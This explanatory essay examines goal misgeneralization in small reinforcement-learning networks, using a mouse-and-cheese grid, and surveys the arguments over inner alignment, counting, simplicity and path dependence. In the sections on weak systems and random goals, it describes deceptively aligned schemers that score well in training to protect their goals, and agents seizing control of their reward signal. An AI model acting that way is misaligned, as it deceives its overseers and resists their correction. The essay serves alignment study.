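# Wrong objectives in low-capability neural networks with small training loss, and how to check for them

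## The claim and the terms it uses

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers a little at a time until the network does well on a set of training examples. Doing well on those examples does not determine what the network will do on other inputs. Sometimes a network scores well in training by pursuing a goal that coincides with the intended one only in some situations. One explanation is that training stops at the first set of parameters that scores well enough, and this set may not encode the goal the designer had in mind. Writers on AI risk usually make this argument about powerful future systems. It also applies to small, weak networks, where it is easier to check because a weak network cannot hide anything.

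### A mouse, a grid and some cheese

One small task is enough to introduce the terms. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses computer-generated mazes in which a mouse looks for a piece of cheese, usually in the top-left corner. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the task to an open 11 by 11 grid surrounded by a wall. The mouse starts on one cell and the cheese lies on another, which makes 121 × 120 = 14,520 possible situations. At each step the mouse moves up, down, left or right, and the episode ends when it reaches the cheese or time runs out.

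A neural network steers the mouse, which is a marker on the grid. The network takes in a table of numbers that marks the walls, the mouse and the cheese, and outputs a probability for each of the four moves. This rule for turning situations into moves is the policy, and changing the network's parameters changes it. The specified reward is the reward function that the designer wrote, in this case 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for everything else. The return is the total reward from an episode, discounted for delay. A mouse that needs n steps to reach the cheese gets a return of γⁿ⁻¹, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. With γ at 0.98, a mouse that starts ten steps away can get at most 0.98⁹, or about 0.83. Regret is how far a policy's expected return falls short of the best achievable return.

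The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on the training data, and training reduces it. For a network that labels pictures, the loss grows with the errors in its labels. For the mouse, regret can serve as the loss, since lowering regret is equivalent to raising expected return.

The usual way to lower a loss is gradient descent. Write w for the full list of parameters and L(w) for the loss they give. The gradient ∇L(w) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the method takes a small step the opposite way and then repeats:

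wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With the mouse, the training program has to estimate the gradient from experience, so it runs a batch of episodes under the current policy and adjusts the parameters to make moves that led to high returns more probable. Researchers are still studying how this rule behaves in large networks, and Cohen (2026), in *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, calls it the simplest optimization algorithm that they do not yet understand in deep learning. This matters because the claim is partly about which parameters the rule reaches.

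Suppose the cheese lies in the corner in 99 of every 100 episodes and on a random cell in the other one. With γ at 0.98 and enough time to finish, a mouse that always takes a shortest path to the cheese earns about 0.836 on average. A mouse that ignores the cheese and always takes a shortest path to the corner earns at least 0.827. The difference is about one percent. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, which means that pursuing it leads to nearly the same behaviour as pursuing the intended goal in training, but to different behaviour elsewhere. An episode with the cheese in the bottom-right cell, for example, is a distinguishing situation, one where pursuing the proxy goal gives a worse result by the specified reward. If the designer always puts the cheese in the corner, training covers only 120 of the 14,520 situations, and the two goals agree in all 120.

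### Four steps that can fail separately

The claim about training runs together four statements, and it is possible to accept some of them and reject others.

1. Many parameter settings give a small loss and act differently outside training.
2. The training process, and not the designer, picks among them.
3. It tends to pick the one it reaches first.
4. That one need not encode the specified reward.

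A low-loss region is a connected set of parameter values that all give a small loss. In the mouse example, one such region could contain policies that go to the corner and another could contain policies that go to the cheese, so there are many settings to pick from. More data does not always help. *The Inner Alignment Problem* (evhub [Evan Hubinger], van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an environment where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward depends on the lamp. An agent that maximizes button presses and an agent that maximizes lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. The delay before each reward is evidence in the data that the reward depends on the lamp, but training cannot distinguish the two agents because it scores only their actions, which are the same.

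The designer does not choose the goal that the network learns. The designer writes the reward function, selects the training situations and sets the network's architecture. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters according to the returns that the policy earns. No one writes the goal into the network or scores the network on which goal it has.

The most contestable of the four claims is that training tends to pick the setting it reaches first. The argument for it is that gradient descent starts from one set of parameters and moves by small local steps, and that a small loss leaves little to correct. In the 99-in-100 grid, a mouse that goes to the corner gets no correction from the 99 cases. But the first setting reached is the final one only if training stops there or nothing pushes the parameters further. Elliott and colleagues describe networks that went through a corner-going stage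 before a cheese-going one, and they note that stopping earlier would have left a "misaligned" policy. They explain the order by simplicity, with simple, high-regret policies coming before complex, low-regret ones. Being reached first, being simple and taking up a lot of parameter space are different properties, and a setting could have one without the others.

The last statement, that a solution *need not* encode the reward, is deliberately modest, and one counterexample is enough to establish it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a stronger claim in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He argued that the first solutions to do roughly what the loss rewards, "in the search ordering of a real-world bounded optimization process", are not inner-aligned, meaning that they do not contain the goal they were trained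 for. A bounded search has limited resources, so it does not examine every solution and choose the best. His main evidence is human evolution, which selected strictly for passing on genes and produced people who do not explicitly pursue that. His claim requires a reason to think that solutions with the right objective generally come late in the search, and whether there is one remains in dispute.

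### Objectives inside and outside the network

The phrase "inner-aligned" comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They use the word *optimizer* only for a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through parameters. They call it the base optimizer, and the base objective is the criterion it uses to select between systems. If the trained network also runs a search of its own, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to select between its outputs. The inner alignment problem is to eliminate the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Outer alignment concerns the gap between the base objective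 and what the programmers intended.

Their example is another maze, where all the doors in training are red and the agent is rewarded for reaching a door. An agent that heads for anything red does just as well in training as one that heads for doors, but it does worse in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

These definitions fit weak networks badly. A small network that steers a mouse may rely on reflexes and not search through anything. By the 2019 definitions, it would then have no mesa-objective, so there would be no gap to eliminate. For such cases, Hubinger and colleagues have a looser notion, the behavioral objective, which is the objective a system appears to optimize, judging by its behavior. They warn that even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, to behave like a bottle cap, and that knowing this is not useful. The similar term *learned objective* means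 the goal that best accounts for what the trained network does, including in situations unlike training. This goal need not be written anywhere in the network. "Go to the corner" counts as the learned objective only if it predicts where the mouse will go when the cheese is somewhere new.

*Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent*, a 2020 forum post, points out a second definition of inner alignment that was already in use, under which inner alignment fails when a system's capabilities carry over to new situations but its objective does not. This definition doesn't require the network to perform a search internally, so it fits the mouse better.

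The post instead defines both words in its title with formulas. It treats gradient descent as the system under study and the network as its product. Capability is the long-run average of L(t) − L(0), the change in the loss since the start of training. Alignment is the summed change in the loss divided by the summed change in the quantity that gradient descent is "truly" minimizing. The post takes that quantity to be the total size of the gradients, because gradient descent stops wherever the gradient reaches zero, even if the loss is lower elsewhere. Under these definitions, two training runs that stop at a good minimum and a poor one count as equally capable but differently aligned. A run whose learning rate never shrinks, so that it circles a minimum without settling, counts as less capable.

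So the formulas distinguish a weak training procedure from a misaligned one, but they can't do the same for a trained network. They depend only on the loss and gradients during training, so a mouse that goes to the corner and a mouse that goes to the cheese would get identical scores if their curves matched. According to the post, adding neurons to a network improves its alignment but does not systematically improve its capability. By that definition, a network too small for its task is badly aligned, though most people would just call it weak. The post also proposes checking whether the ratio holds when the dataset changes, but that compares training runs and does not test a trained network in a new setting. The formula for the "true" objective also fails, as the post's author conceded in the comments.

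### What changes when the system is weak

One common worry about trained systems is that good behaviour in training might be an act. Hubinger and colleagues use the term deceptive alignment for a system that models the base objective well enough to pursue it as a means to some other end. Such a system needs knowledge about its own training. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use the term *situational awareness* for the ability to apply such knowledge, for example about which behaviour human supervisors are looking for, or about the algorithms and data that people are probably using to train the system. The network that controls the mouse lacks this ability, since its only input is the position of some walls, a mouse and a piece of cheese. It goes to the corner during training because training made that behaviour probable, so an experimenter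 who moves the cheese can interpret the result without worrying that the network is pretending.

Two other kinds of failure can look much the same from outside. One is a badly written reward. Ngo and colleagues cite the case of a simulated claw that human raters were training to grasp a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it looked like a grasp, and the raters mistakenly rewarded it. The mouse's reward, by contrast, is correct. It rewards reaching the cheese wherever the cheese is, so a mouse that walks past the cheese to sit in the corner scores badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state their assumption that the reward is correct, and concede that real reward functions may go wrong in exactly these rare cases.

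Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations after training on a correct reward. It differs from capability failure, in which the system cannot do the task in the new situation, whatever its goal. When the cheese is moved away from the corner, a mouse that bumps into a wall until time runs out shows a capability failure, and a mouse that walks straight to the empty corner shows a wrong goal. Weak networks produce a lot of behaviour between these two cases. In the grid used by Elliott and colleagues, an early policy moves up or left with equal probability wherever the cheese is, and eventually gets the mouse to the corner. One could describe this as pursuing the corner, or as a reflex in a network that has not yet learned to respond to anything on the grid. Episodes with the cheese in the corner are not enough to determine which description is better.

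The word *alignment* is part of the trouble. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that if alignment means doing what the programmer intends, then a chess program that wins more games is both more capable and more aligned, because its programmers intended it to win. Under this definition, every capability failure is also an alignment failure. Asking which goal best predicts the network's behaviour avoids this problem, but the question has an answer only when the network is competent enough for its behaviour to indicate a goal.

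Low capability can also conceal a wrong objective without any deception. evhub and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence, and which mistakenly treats the dirt it removes as destroyed. It cleans well because of this mistake and would stop cleaning if the mistake were corrected. Ngo and colleagues make the related point that giving a planning system a better model of how the world responds to actions should reduce capability failures but could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the system would plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

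## Arguments for and against expecting the wrong objective

Showing that training is likely to produce a wrong objective is harder than showing that it can, and the arguments that it is likely are mostly informal. Some apply to the mouse's network, while others apply only to highly capable systems.

### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky compares gradient descent to evolution by natural selection, since both are searches that keep whatever scores well. Natural selection scored our ancestors on inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on through its own offspring or through relatives. It produced humans, who want food, company and sex for their own sake and sometimes decide not to have children. So a search that scores strictly on one objective can produce something that pursues others, and Yudkowsky expects gradient descent to do the same.

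The example shows that such a gap can arise, but because it is a single case, it is much weaker evidence about how often one does. Hubinger and colleagues call it "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky later wrote with Nate Soares, rests its thesis on this analogy and presents no theory that data could falsify.

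Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, replies that a child's learning is a closer comparison than evolution. Every child is born with brain circuits that respond to things like sugar and pain, and these signals change the child's brain until the child cares about particular people, foods and activities. This has happened billions of times, and each case, like the training of a neural network, consists of many small adjustments to a single learner. Turner accepts that brains differ from artificial networks, but he thinks evolution differs from them more in almost every relevant way.

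Quintin Pope, who also works on alignment, points out that natural selection acts on genes, which set up a brain's learning process and reward circuits but not what an adult wants, whereas gradient descent directly changes the parameters that produce the behaviour. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour people who cared about it. Hubinger and colleagues had similarly argued that humans would have needed an inborn model of DNA to care about their genes, since nothing they could see or touch revealed that DNA existed. The mouse's network does not have this obstacle, because its input includes the position of the cheese at every step.

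Pope also disputes Yudkowsky's example of ice cream, which did not exist when human tastes evolved. Ice cream triggers the circuits for sugar and fat, so eating it produces reward, and people learn to want it. On this account, ice cream is closer to a badly written reward than to a wrong goal learned from a correct reward. Animal breeding might be a better comparison, because breeders choose what to select for and can change their minds along the way. Breeders have produced tame and useful dogs, but also pugs that struggle to breathe, a trait they were not selecting for.

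These replies weaken the analogy as a forecast, but evolution is still an existence proof that selecting for one objective can produce agents that pursue another. Turner regards human values as a failure of inner alignment relative to the brain's reward system, so his preferred comparison also ends with learned goals that differ from the training signal. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) uses evolution as a counterexample to the common inference that selecting agents for high reward will produce agents that pursue reward, because selecting for genetic fitness did not produce organisms that pursue genetic fitness.

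The analogy to human evolution is of little use for weak networks. The clearest cases of humans departing from genetic fitness, such as using contraception, involve planning and invention, which small networks don't do.

### Which solution training reaches first

Hubinger and colleagues give a mechanism by which a proxy goal could come first in the search. Its premises are:

1. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter to lower the loss, given the current values of all the others.
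2. A component that is useful only in combination with others therefore gets little reinforcement until the others exist.
3. Pursuing the intended objective requires every component that pursuing the proxy requires, and at least one more.

One argument for expecting the wrong objective is that training should tend to produce systems that pursue a proxy before it produces systems that pursue the intended objective. A planning system must model how its actions affect some proxy. An aligned system must also model how the proxy affects the base objective, and this second model is useless without the first.

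The argument still applies if the network does not plan. To reach the top-left corner of an open grid, the network can move the mouse up or left without using any information about the mouse's surroundings. To reach the cheese, it must locate the cheese and the mouse in its input, compare their positions and choose a move accordingly. Detecting the cheese does not improve the return until a later part of the network uses the result.

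However, this argument is about which kind of objective a system learns first. Hubinger and colleagues present it as informal and say that a system that starts out pursuing proxies might later become more robustly aligned.

Training might still produce a system that pursues the proxy if doing so takes less computation. A person who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing decades later, whereas a person who dislikes pain can skip this calculation. If training penalizes computation, a system that pursues a proxy could win even though it would score worse without the penalty. Even a small penalty could be enough. In the mouse's 99-in-100 grid, going to the corner lowers return by at most about 0.009. Designers often add a penalty on large parameters to the loss. If going to the cheese required larger parameters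 that raised this penalty by 0.01, going to the corner would have the better total score.

Low capability can itself contribute to a wrong objective. A network too small to represent the intended objective can at best approximate it, however long it trains. Hubinger and colleagues list this as a separate source of misalignment, which more capacity should reduce. In a very small network, this kind of misalignment would be hard to distinguish from a capability failure.

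### Whether the first solution lasts

Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* contrasts two pictures of training that bear on how much the order of learning matters. With high path dependence, separate training runs can end in very different networks because of what each learned along the way. With low path dependence, similar runs converge on essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on. As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger noted that copies of one language model, trained further on the same data, sometimes generalize quite differently. His evidence for low path dependence was grokking, in which a small network gets its training examples right long before it learns a rule that works on new ones. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought that real training could lie anywhere between the two. The talk's later discussion of deception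 concerns systems that fully understand what their designers want, so it doesn't help with low-capability networks, but the distinction applies to networks of any size.

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, describe how an early solution could persist. A feature that the network learns early may "screen off" a later one by already doing its job, which leaves little loss to drive the later one's development. They also describe the opposite case, in which a component that forms late in training wipes out earlier ones. They distinguish whether the finished network can be predicted from the network halfway through training from whether one run can be predicted from another, and leave open how the answers are related.

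The search-order argument depends on the first of these questions. Suppose every run first produces a mouse that goes to the corner and later turns it into one that goes to the cheese. The runs all agree, but the proxy does not last. Now suppose instead that in half the runs the mouse learns to go to the corner first and never stops. The proxy lasts in those runs, but a designer could try several runs and keep a good one.

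Under low path dependence, an objective gains no advantage from being learned first, but the training process's other biases can still favour the wrong one. Hubinger's talk includes an example from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk. A network learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another, and then has to classify the same shapes with the colours swapped. According to Hubinger, it always goes by colour. A designer who wanted it to go by shape would have to change the data, because training again on the same data would give the same result.

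Mikhail Samin, who writes about AI risk, has suggested that gradient descent may be good at reaching distant, low-loss regions regardless of its route. He bases this on studies of the internals of networks that grok. In these networks, the general solution begins to develop at the start of training, alongside memorization, and takes over once it is precise enough to give correct answers. Samin says it is unclear how far this extends to other networks. If it extends far, reaching a small loss first does not make a solution more likely to be the one training ends with.

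Even then, something has to move the parameters towards the distant solution. If the cheese is in the corner in every episode, a mouse that takes a shortest path to the corner already earns the maximum return, so learning to find the cheese would not improve it. In the 99-in-100 grid, training favours finding the cheese, but only weakly. Whether a long enough run would learn to do so probably varies between training setups, as a commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post pointed out. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on small networks, so the question is easier to settle for them than for large ones.

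### Counting the objectives that fit

The counting argument compares the objectives a network could end up with, without considering how training reaches them. Many objectives would lead to good behaviour on the training data, and only one or a few of them are what the designer intended, so a network that does well in training probably has one of the others. Hubinger and colleagues make this argument for cases where the training environment cannot distinguish between many objectives, a problem they call unidentifiability. They conclude that most systems that do well in such cases will be pseudo-aligned (matching the intended objective only on the training data) rather than robustly aligned.

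Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* applies the same reasoning to schemers, or deceptively aligned systems. Almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer to get high reward, while a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do so. In this sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers get high reward. Carlsmith's argument requires a system that can reason about its own training. The argument from unidentifiability does not, although it was stated for networks that run an internal search.

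Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond with a parody of the counting argument. They consider a neural network trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every problem. Of these, 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 get all the training examples right, and almost all of those get nearly every other problem wrong. By the same reasoning, the network should fail on new problems, but networks trained on this task do generalize.

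Networks can fit their training data with solutions that fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded bad performance on held-out data. The resulting networks got nearly every training example right but less than 53 percent of the test examples, where guessing would get 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 percent on the test examples, even though the bad solutions often lay close to the good ones in parameter space.

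They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every outcome equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule's results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, if the only two outcomes are that an event happens or that it doesn't, the rule assigns every event a probability of one half.

Suppose the cheese is always in the corner of the grid in training, and that a policy assigns one fixed move to each situation. Training covers 120 situations and leaves 14,400 open, so there are 4¹⁴⁴⁰⁰ ways to fill in the rest. Fewer than one in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ of these always move the mouse closer to the cheese, and fewer than one in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ always head for the corner. Nearly all are aimless, so counting behaviours gives a reason to expect capability failure, but not competent pursuit of a wrong goal. Predicting such pursuit requires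 counting goals instead, and the result then depends on which goals are listed. If the list is only "the corner" and "the cheese", one of the two goals is wrong, but a more inventive list would contain dozens of wrong goals.

The parody refutes the step from "more numerous" to "more likely", but it does not show that training finds the intended objective. In the addition example, the test problems come from the same pool as the training problems, and each has one right answer. A mouse that goes to the corner also passes every test in which the cheese is in the corner. Belrose and Pope point to findings by John Miller and colleagues that training performance predicts test performance well even when the test data look fairly different. However, test data can look different from the training data without including any situation in which the intended objective and a wrong one lead to different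 behavior.

### Whether the intended objective is the simple one

If training does not sample evenly from the solutions that fit the data, a common view is that it favours simple functions, an idea that has been formalised in learning theory. This would explain why networks learn addition from 992 examples. A preference for simple functions helps the designer with objectives only when the intended objective is the simplest one that fits the data. In the grid it probably isn't, because "go to the corner" doesn't involve the cheese.

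Hubinger and colleagues expect that in most cases several wrong objectives will be simpler than any right one, because there are more wrong objectives and so more chances for one to be very simple. This repairs the counting argument by making the number of wrong objectives matter indirectly. The argument now only has to assume that training prefers simple objectives, rather than that it picks one at random.

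Belrose and Pope reject a similar argument about schemers because "simplicity" is ambiguous. If a simple hypothesis is one with a short description, in a language that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then "simple" just means "likely", and calling the wrong objective simpler assumes the conclusion. They propose studying what network training favours instead. The repaired argument also depends on intended objectives not being unusually simple. They may be, because designers tend to intend things that are easy to describe, such as "reach the cheese". But this ease of description may not matter, since a short description in English need not correspond to a simple function of a table of numbers.

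The remaining disagreement is narrower than the one over counting. A designer could do little if the outcome of training were chaotic, but if training predictably favours the simplest objective, the designer can change which objective is simplest given the data, for example by moving the cheese around. This is easy in the grid because the designer knows which two goals compete. It is harder when nobody has thought of the proxy, and knowing that training favours simplicity would not alert the designer to it. None of this requires a capable system, and the problem may even be worse in a small network if it has less room for a complicated solution.

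### Random goals and the gradient

Samin makes the stronger claim that training leaves the goals of highly capable systems essentially random. He considers a system that has long-term goals, knows it is in training, and knows that training will change it if it scores badly. Such a system will get as much reward as it can to protect its goals, whatever they are. Two such systems with different goals therefore get the same reward, and because gradient descent responds only to differences in reward, it does not favor either system's goals. Samin allows that goals with short descriptions might have an advantage, but he thinks designers have no way to control the result. Drawing on his suggestion about distant low-loss regions, he also argues that even if a system had acceptable goals halfway through training, further training could replace it with a more capable one whose goals are stored elsewhere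 in the parameters.

The argument does not support the claim about weak networks, because it assumes situational awareness, which they lack. If the mouse's network had a goal other than the intended one, the mouse would move differently and earn a different return in any situation that distinguishes the two goals, and the gradient would reflect that difference. The two goals can earn equal returns in the grid only if the training situations fail to distinguish them, which the designer can fix.

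### Habits instead of an objective

So far every argument has assumed that a trained network has an objective, right or wrong. Turner's essay on reward questions that assumption for reinforcement learning, in particular for methods that adjust a policy directly from its returns and do not use a model of the environment. In one of the simplest of these, REINFORCE, the update after an episode is

w ← w + η Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

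Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the move the mouse made, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave that move, and Gₜ is the return from step t onwards. Each term makes the move more probable in that situation, in proportion to the return that followed. Reward appears only as a multiplier. The network never receives it as an input, and the formula contains no description of what the reward was for.

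Reward strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded behaviour, so Turner concludes that it is a mistake to think of reward as the goal an agent acquires. If a designer rewards a robot for putting trash in a bin, training will strengthen the computations that recognise, approach and grasp trash, but not necessarily any thoughts about reward. He also notes that selecting for reward selects equally for everything that reliably accompanies it, such as redness in the maze with red doors.

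He mainly argues against the idea that very capable agents will come to care about the reward signal itself, to the point of seizing control of it. Part of his argument concerns agents that understand their own training well enough to avoid the reward button, and that part does not apply to weak networks. The mouse could not pursue the reward signal, because nothing in its input represents that signal. For such a network, the only question is whether it pursues the outcome that earns the reward.

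Textbooks contain theorems guaranteeing that certain algorithms converge on a policy that maximizes reward. Turner answers that the theorems' conditions fail in the real world, where no agent can try everything. This answer is weaker for a small grid, where a program can visit all 14,520 situations many times. An algorithm that keeps a separate entry for each situation will then end up with the best move in all of them. But if the cheese never leaves the corner, the 14,400 entries for other cheese positions receive no information. A neural network will still output some move in those situations, and the theorems do not determine which.

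A commenter on the essay agreed that learned policies are probably not pure optimizers of anything, but doubted Turner's particular account because practitioners do use gradient descent to find policies that get a lot of reward. The two descriptions are compatible in situations that training covered, where a policy made of habits can earn nearly the maximum return. They differ in new situations, where a habit applies according to whatever triggers it, whether or not that earns reward.

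Belrose and Pope hold a related position, which they call goal reductionism. They think a network learns many heuristics that are active in different contexts, and that people talk about goals to summarize the resulting behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at flies is after flies or small black dots, since either target would serve it equally well where most such dots are flies. Belrose and Pope think the puzzle has no precise answer and doesn't need one, provided the frog behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. An experimenter could still test whether the frog snaps at a black pellet.

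They also warn against inferring a system's goal from an objective stored inside it. Imagine a hospital planner that generates many possible surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. The planner has an explicit objective, which is to minimize the classifier's rating of lawsuit risk. Yet with enough plans to choose from, it might pick one that has staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, because such a plan exploits the classifier's errors.

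If Turner and Belrose and Pope are right, the claim about small training losses can be restated in terms of learned responses rather than a wrong goal. Training strengthens certain responses in the situations it covers, and a small loss does not determine how they extend to other situations. Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese whenever the cheese is within three cells, and to the corner otherwise. Neither "reach the cheese" nor "reach the corner" describes its behaviour well. An experimenter can still measure how much of that behaviour each goal predicts, and might find that the mouse mostly goes to the corner in situations where the two goals predict different behaviour.

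## What the mathematics shows about small loss and wrong objectives

Two mathematical results specify how small the training loss is, how rare the distinguishing situations are, and what makes one policy simpler than another, which informal arguments about wrong objectives rarely do. A theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues gives conditions under which a policy that pursues the proxy goal can still have a small loss. A formula from statistics, which Elliott and colleagues have extended to reinforcement learning, gives conditions under which an idealized learner would settle on such a policy.

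### Policies that a small loss leaves open

Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat both the true goal, which is the specified reward, and the proxy goal as reward functions, scaled so that returns lie between 0 and 1, as the mouse's already do. They assume that the policy fully observes its situation, and they classify situations by what happens when a policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly.

A situation is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. The mouse's grid with the cheese in the corner is an example. Training in such a situation cannot penalize a policy for pursuing the proxy goal optimally.

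A situation is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than C. Suppose the proxy goal rewards the mouse only for the first time it reaches the corner. Stopping there and going on to fetch the cheese are then both optimal for the proxy goal. The situation is still distinguishing, because a mouse that stops loses the whole value of the cheese.

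The number C sets how much discounted reward the mistake has to lose. With a discount factor of 0.98, a mouse that never reaches cheese n steps away loses 0.98ⁿ⁻¹. If C is 0.8, the cheese has to start within 12 steps of the mouse. If C is 0.68, the cheese can start at any distance in the 11 by 11 grid, because the mouse and the cheese are never more than 20 steps apart and 0.98¹⁹ is about 0.681.

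Let α be the share of distinguishing situations in training and β their larger share in deployment, with every other situation non-distinguishing. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider every policy whose average return in training is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. They prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies

- is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and
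- falls short of the best true return in deployment by more than βC.

The proof constructs the policy so that in each distinguishing situation, it follows a proxy-optimal policy that loses more than C. In every other situation, it follows any proxy-optimal policy, which by definition is also optimal for the true goal. In training, it loses nothing in a share 1 − α of situations and at most 1 in the rest, so its average loss of return is at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of situations, so its average loss is more than βC.

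Suppose that 1 percent of training situations are distinguishing (α = 0.01), that training gets within 0.02 of the best return (ε = 0.02), that every deployment situation is distinguishing (β = 1), and that C is 0.8. The policy then loses at most 0.01 in training, which is half the tolerance, but more than 0.8 in deployment. If no training situation is distinguishing, the condition holds even with ε = 0, so a policy with a perfect training score can still pursue the proxy goal in deployment.

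The theorem doesn't apply when α exceeds ε, but similar arithmetic shows which policies can stay within the tolerance. A policy that loses more than C in every distinguishing situation loses more than αC in training. With ε at 0.02 and C at 0.8, no such policy is within the tolerance once α reaches 0.025. A policy that fails in only some of the distinguishing situations may still be. If α is 0.1, a policy can lose everything in a fifth of them and stay within 0.02 of the best return. In the grid, that fifth might be the situations with the cheese near the bottom-right cell, and deployment might consist only of those situations.

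These results concern which policies exist. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that their analysis of goal misgeneralization does not model which policies training tends to find. The policy that always goes to the cheese is also within the tolerance. So is a policy that goes to the cheese when it is in the corner and otherwise bumps into a wall until time runs out, since it too loses at most 1, and only in a share α of situations. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect competent pursuit of a wrong goal rather than a plain capability failure. It also covers all possible policies, including some that a small network may be unable to represent.

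The theorem supports two of the four statements in the claim about training: that solutions with a small loss can act differently elsewhere, and that the solution training selects need not encode the specified reward. The theorem assumes that training maximizes the average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that minimizing regret in the worst situations would exclude such policies.

### The same gap when the reward is learned

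The theorem assumes a correct reward. For complicated tasks, designers often can't write one, so they train a network, called a reward model, to predict the reward from examples. They then train a policy to score highly according to the reward model. The question is whether a small error in the reward model guarantees small regret for the policy.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a 2025 conference paper, proves two results that seem to conflict. If the reward model's expected test error is low enough, even the worst-case regret is low. But for any fixed test error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model with that error can produce a policy with high regret.

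Suppose, for example, that the reward model is right everywhere in the grid except on one cell, to which it assigns a reward of 10 instead of 0. If the mouse occupies that cell in a share p of the examples, the model's average error is 10p. A policy that maximizes the predicted reward will go to that cell and ignore the cheese. An average error below 10p would rule out this mistake, so some level of error is low enough for a given data distribution, but no single level is low enough for every distribution because p can always be smaller. A designer who doesn't know which cell the model might get wrong doesn't know p, and so can't tell how low the error needs to be.

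The problem arises because the examples reflect where the mouse used to go, and training the policy sends it somewhere else. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that similar problems persist even with a common precaution, which is to penalize the policy for departing too far from a reference policy.

This is a failure of the reward rather than goal misgeneralization, because the policy pursues the reward it was trained on. The mathematics is similar, though, since in both cases a small average error over the training data only weakly limits what happens in situations the data rarely cover.

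### Measuring how simple a solution is

To predict which of the available policies training will produce, we need to know what kind of policy it tends to produce. A common answer is simple ones, but Belrose and Pope objected that "simple" may just be another word for "likely". Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a measure of simplicity based on the shape of the loss around a solution. Neural networks are singular statistical models, which roughly means that there are many ways to change their parameters without changing what they compute.

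The measure is the local learning coefficient, written λ. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it for a set of parameters w* at a local minimum of the loss, where no small change makes the loss lower. Allow the loss to rise by a small amount r, and let V(r) be the volume of nearby parameters that stay within this allowance. As r shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks too, approximately as

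V(r) ≈ c · r^λ

where c is a constant. In some cases there is an extra logarithmic factor.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the loss w₁² + w₂². The parameters within the allowance r form a disc of area πr, so λ is 1, and cutting r to a sixteenth cuts the area to a sixteenth. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴ instead, λ is 1/4, and the same cut only halves the area. This second loss is zero along both axes, so there are more ways to change the parameters without raising it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a solution with a large coefficient λ as more complex. A small change to such a solution's parameters is more likely to change the loss.

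The coefficient λ is also roughly the number of extra bits of precision needed in the parameters to halve an error that is already small. In a textbook model where every parameter matters, λ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be far smaller, so a network's parameter count is a poor guide to its complexity.

Two properties make λ useful for comparing objectives. First, Lau and colleagues prove that it stays the same under smooth, reversible changes in how one writes the parameters, so it does not depend on an arbitrary choice of description. Second, it depends on the training data, so mechanisms that do not affect the loss on those data do not add to λ, even if they matter a great deal in other situations.

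Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate it. They start at the trained parameters and take many small random steps, with one force pulling towards lower loss and another pulling back to the start. The estimate is

λ̂ = k · (average loss along the walk − loss at w*)

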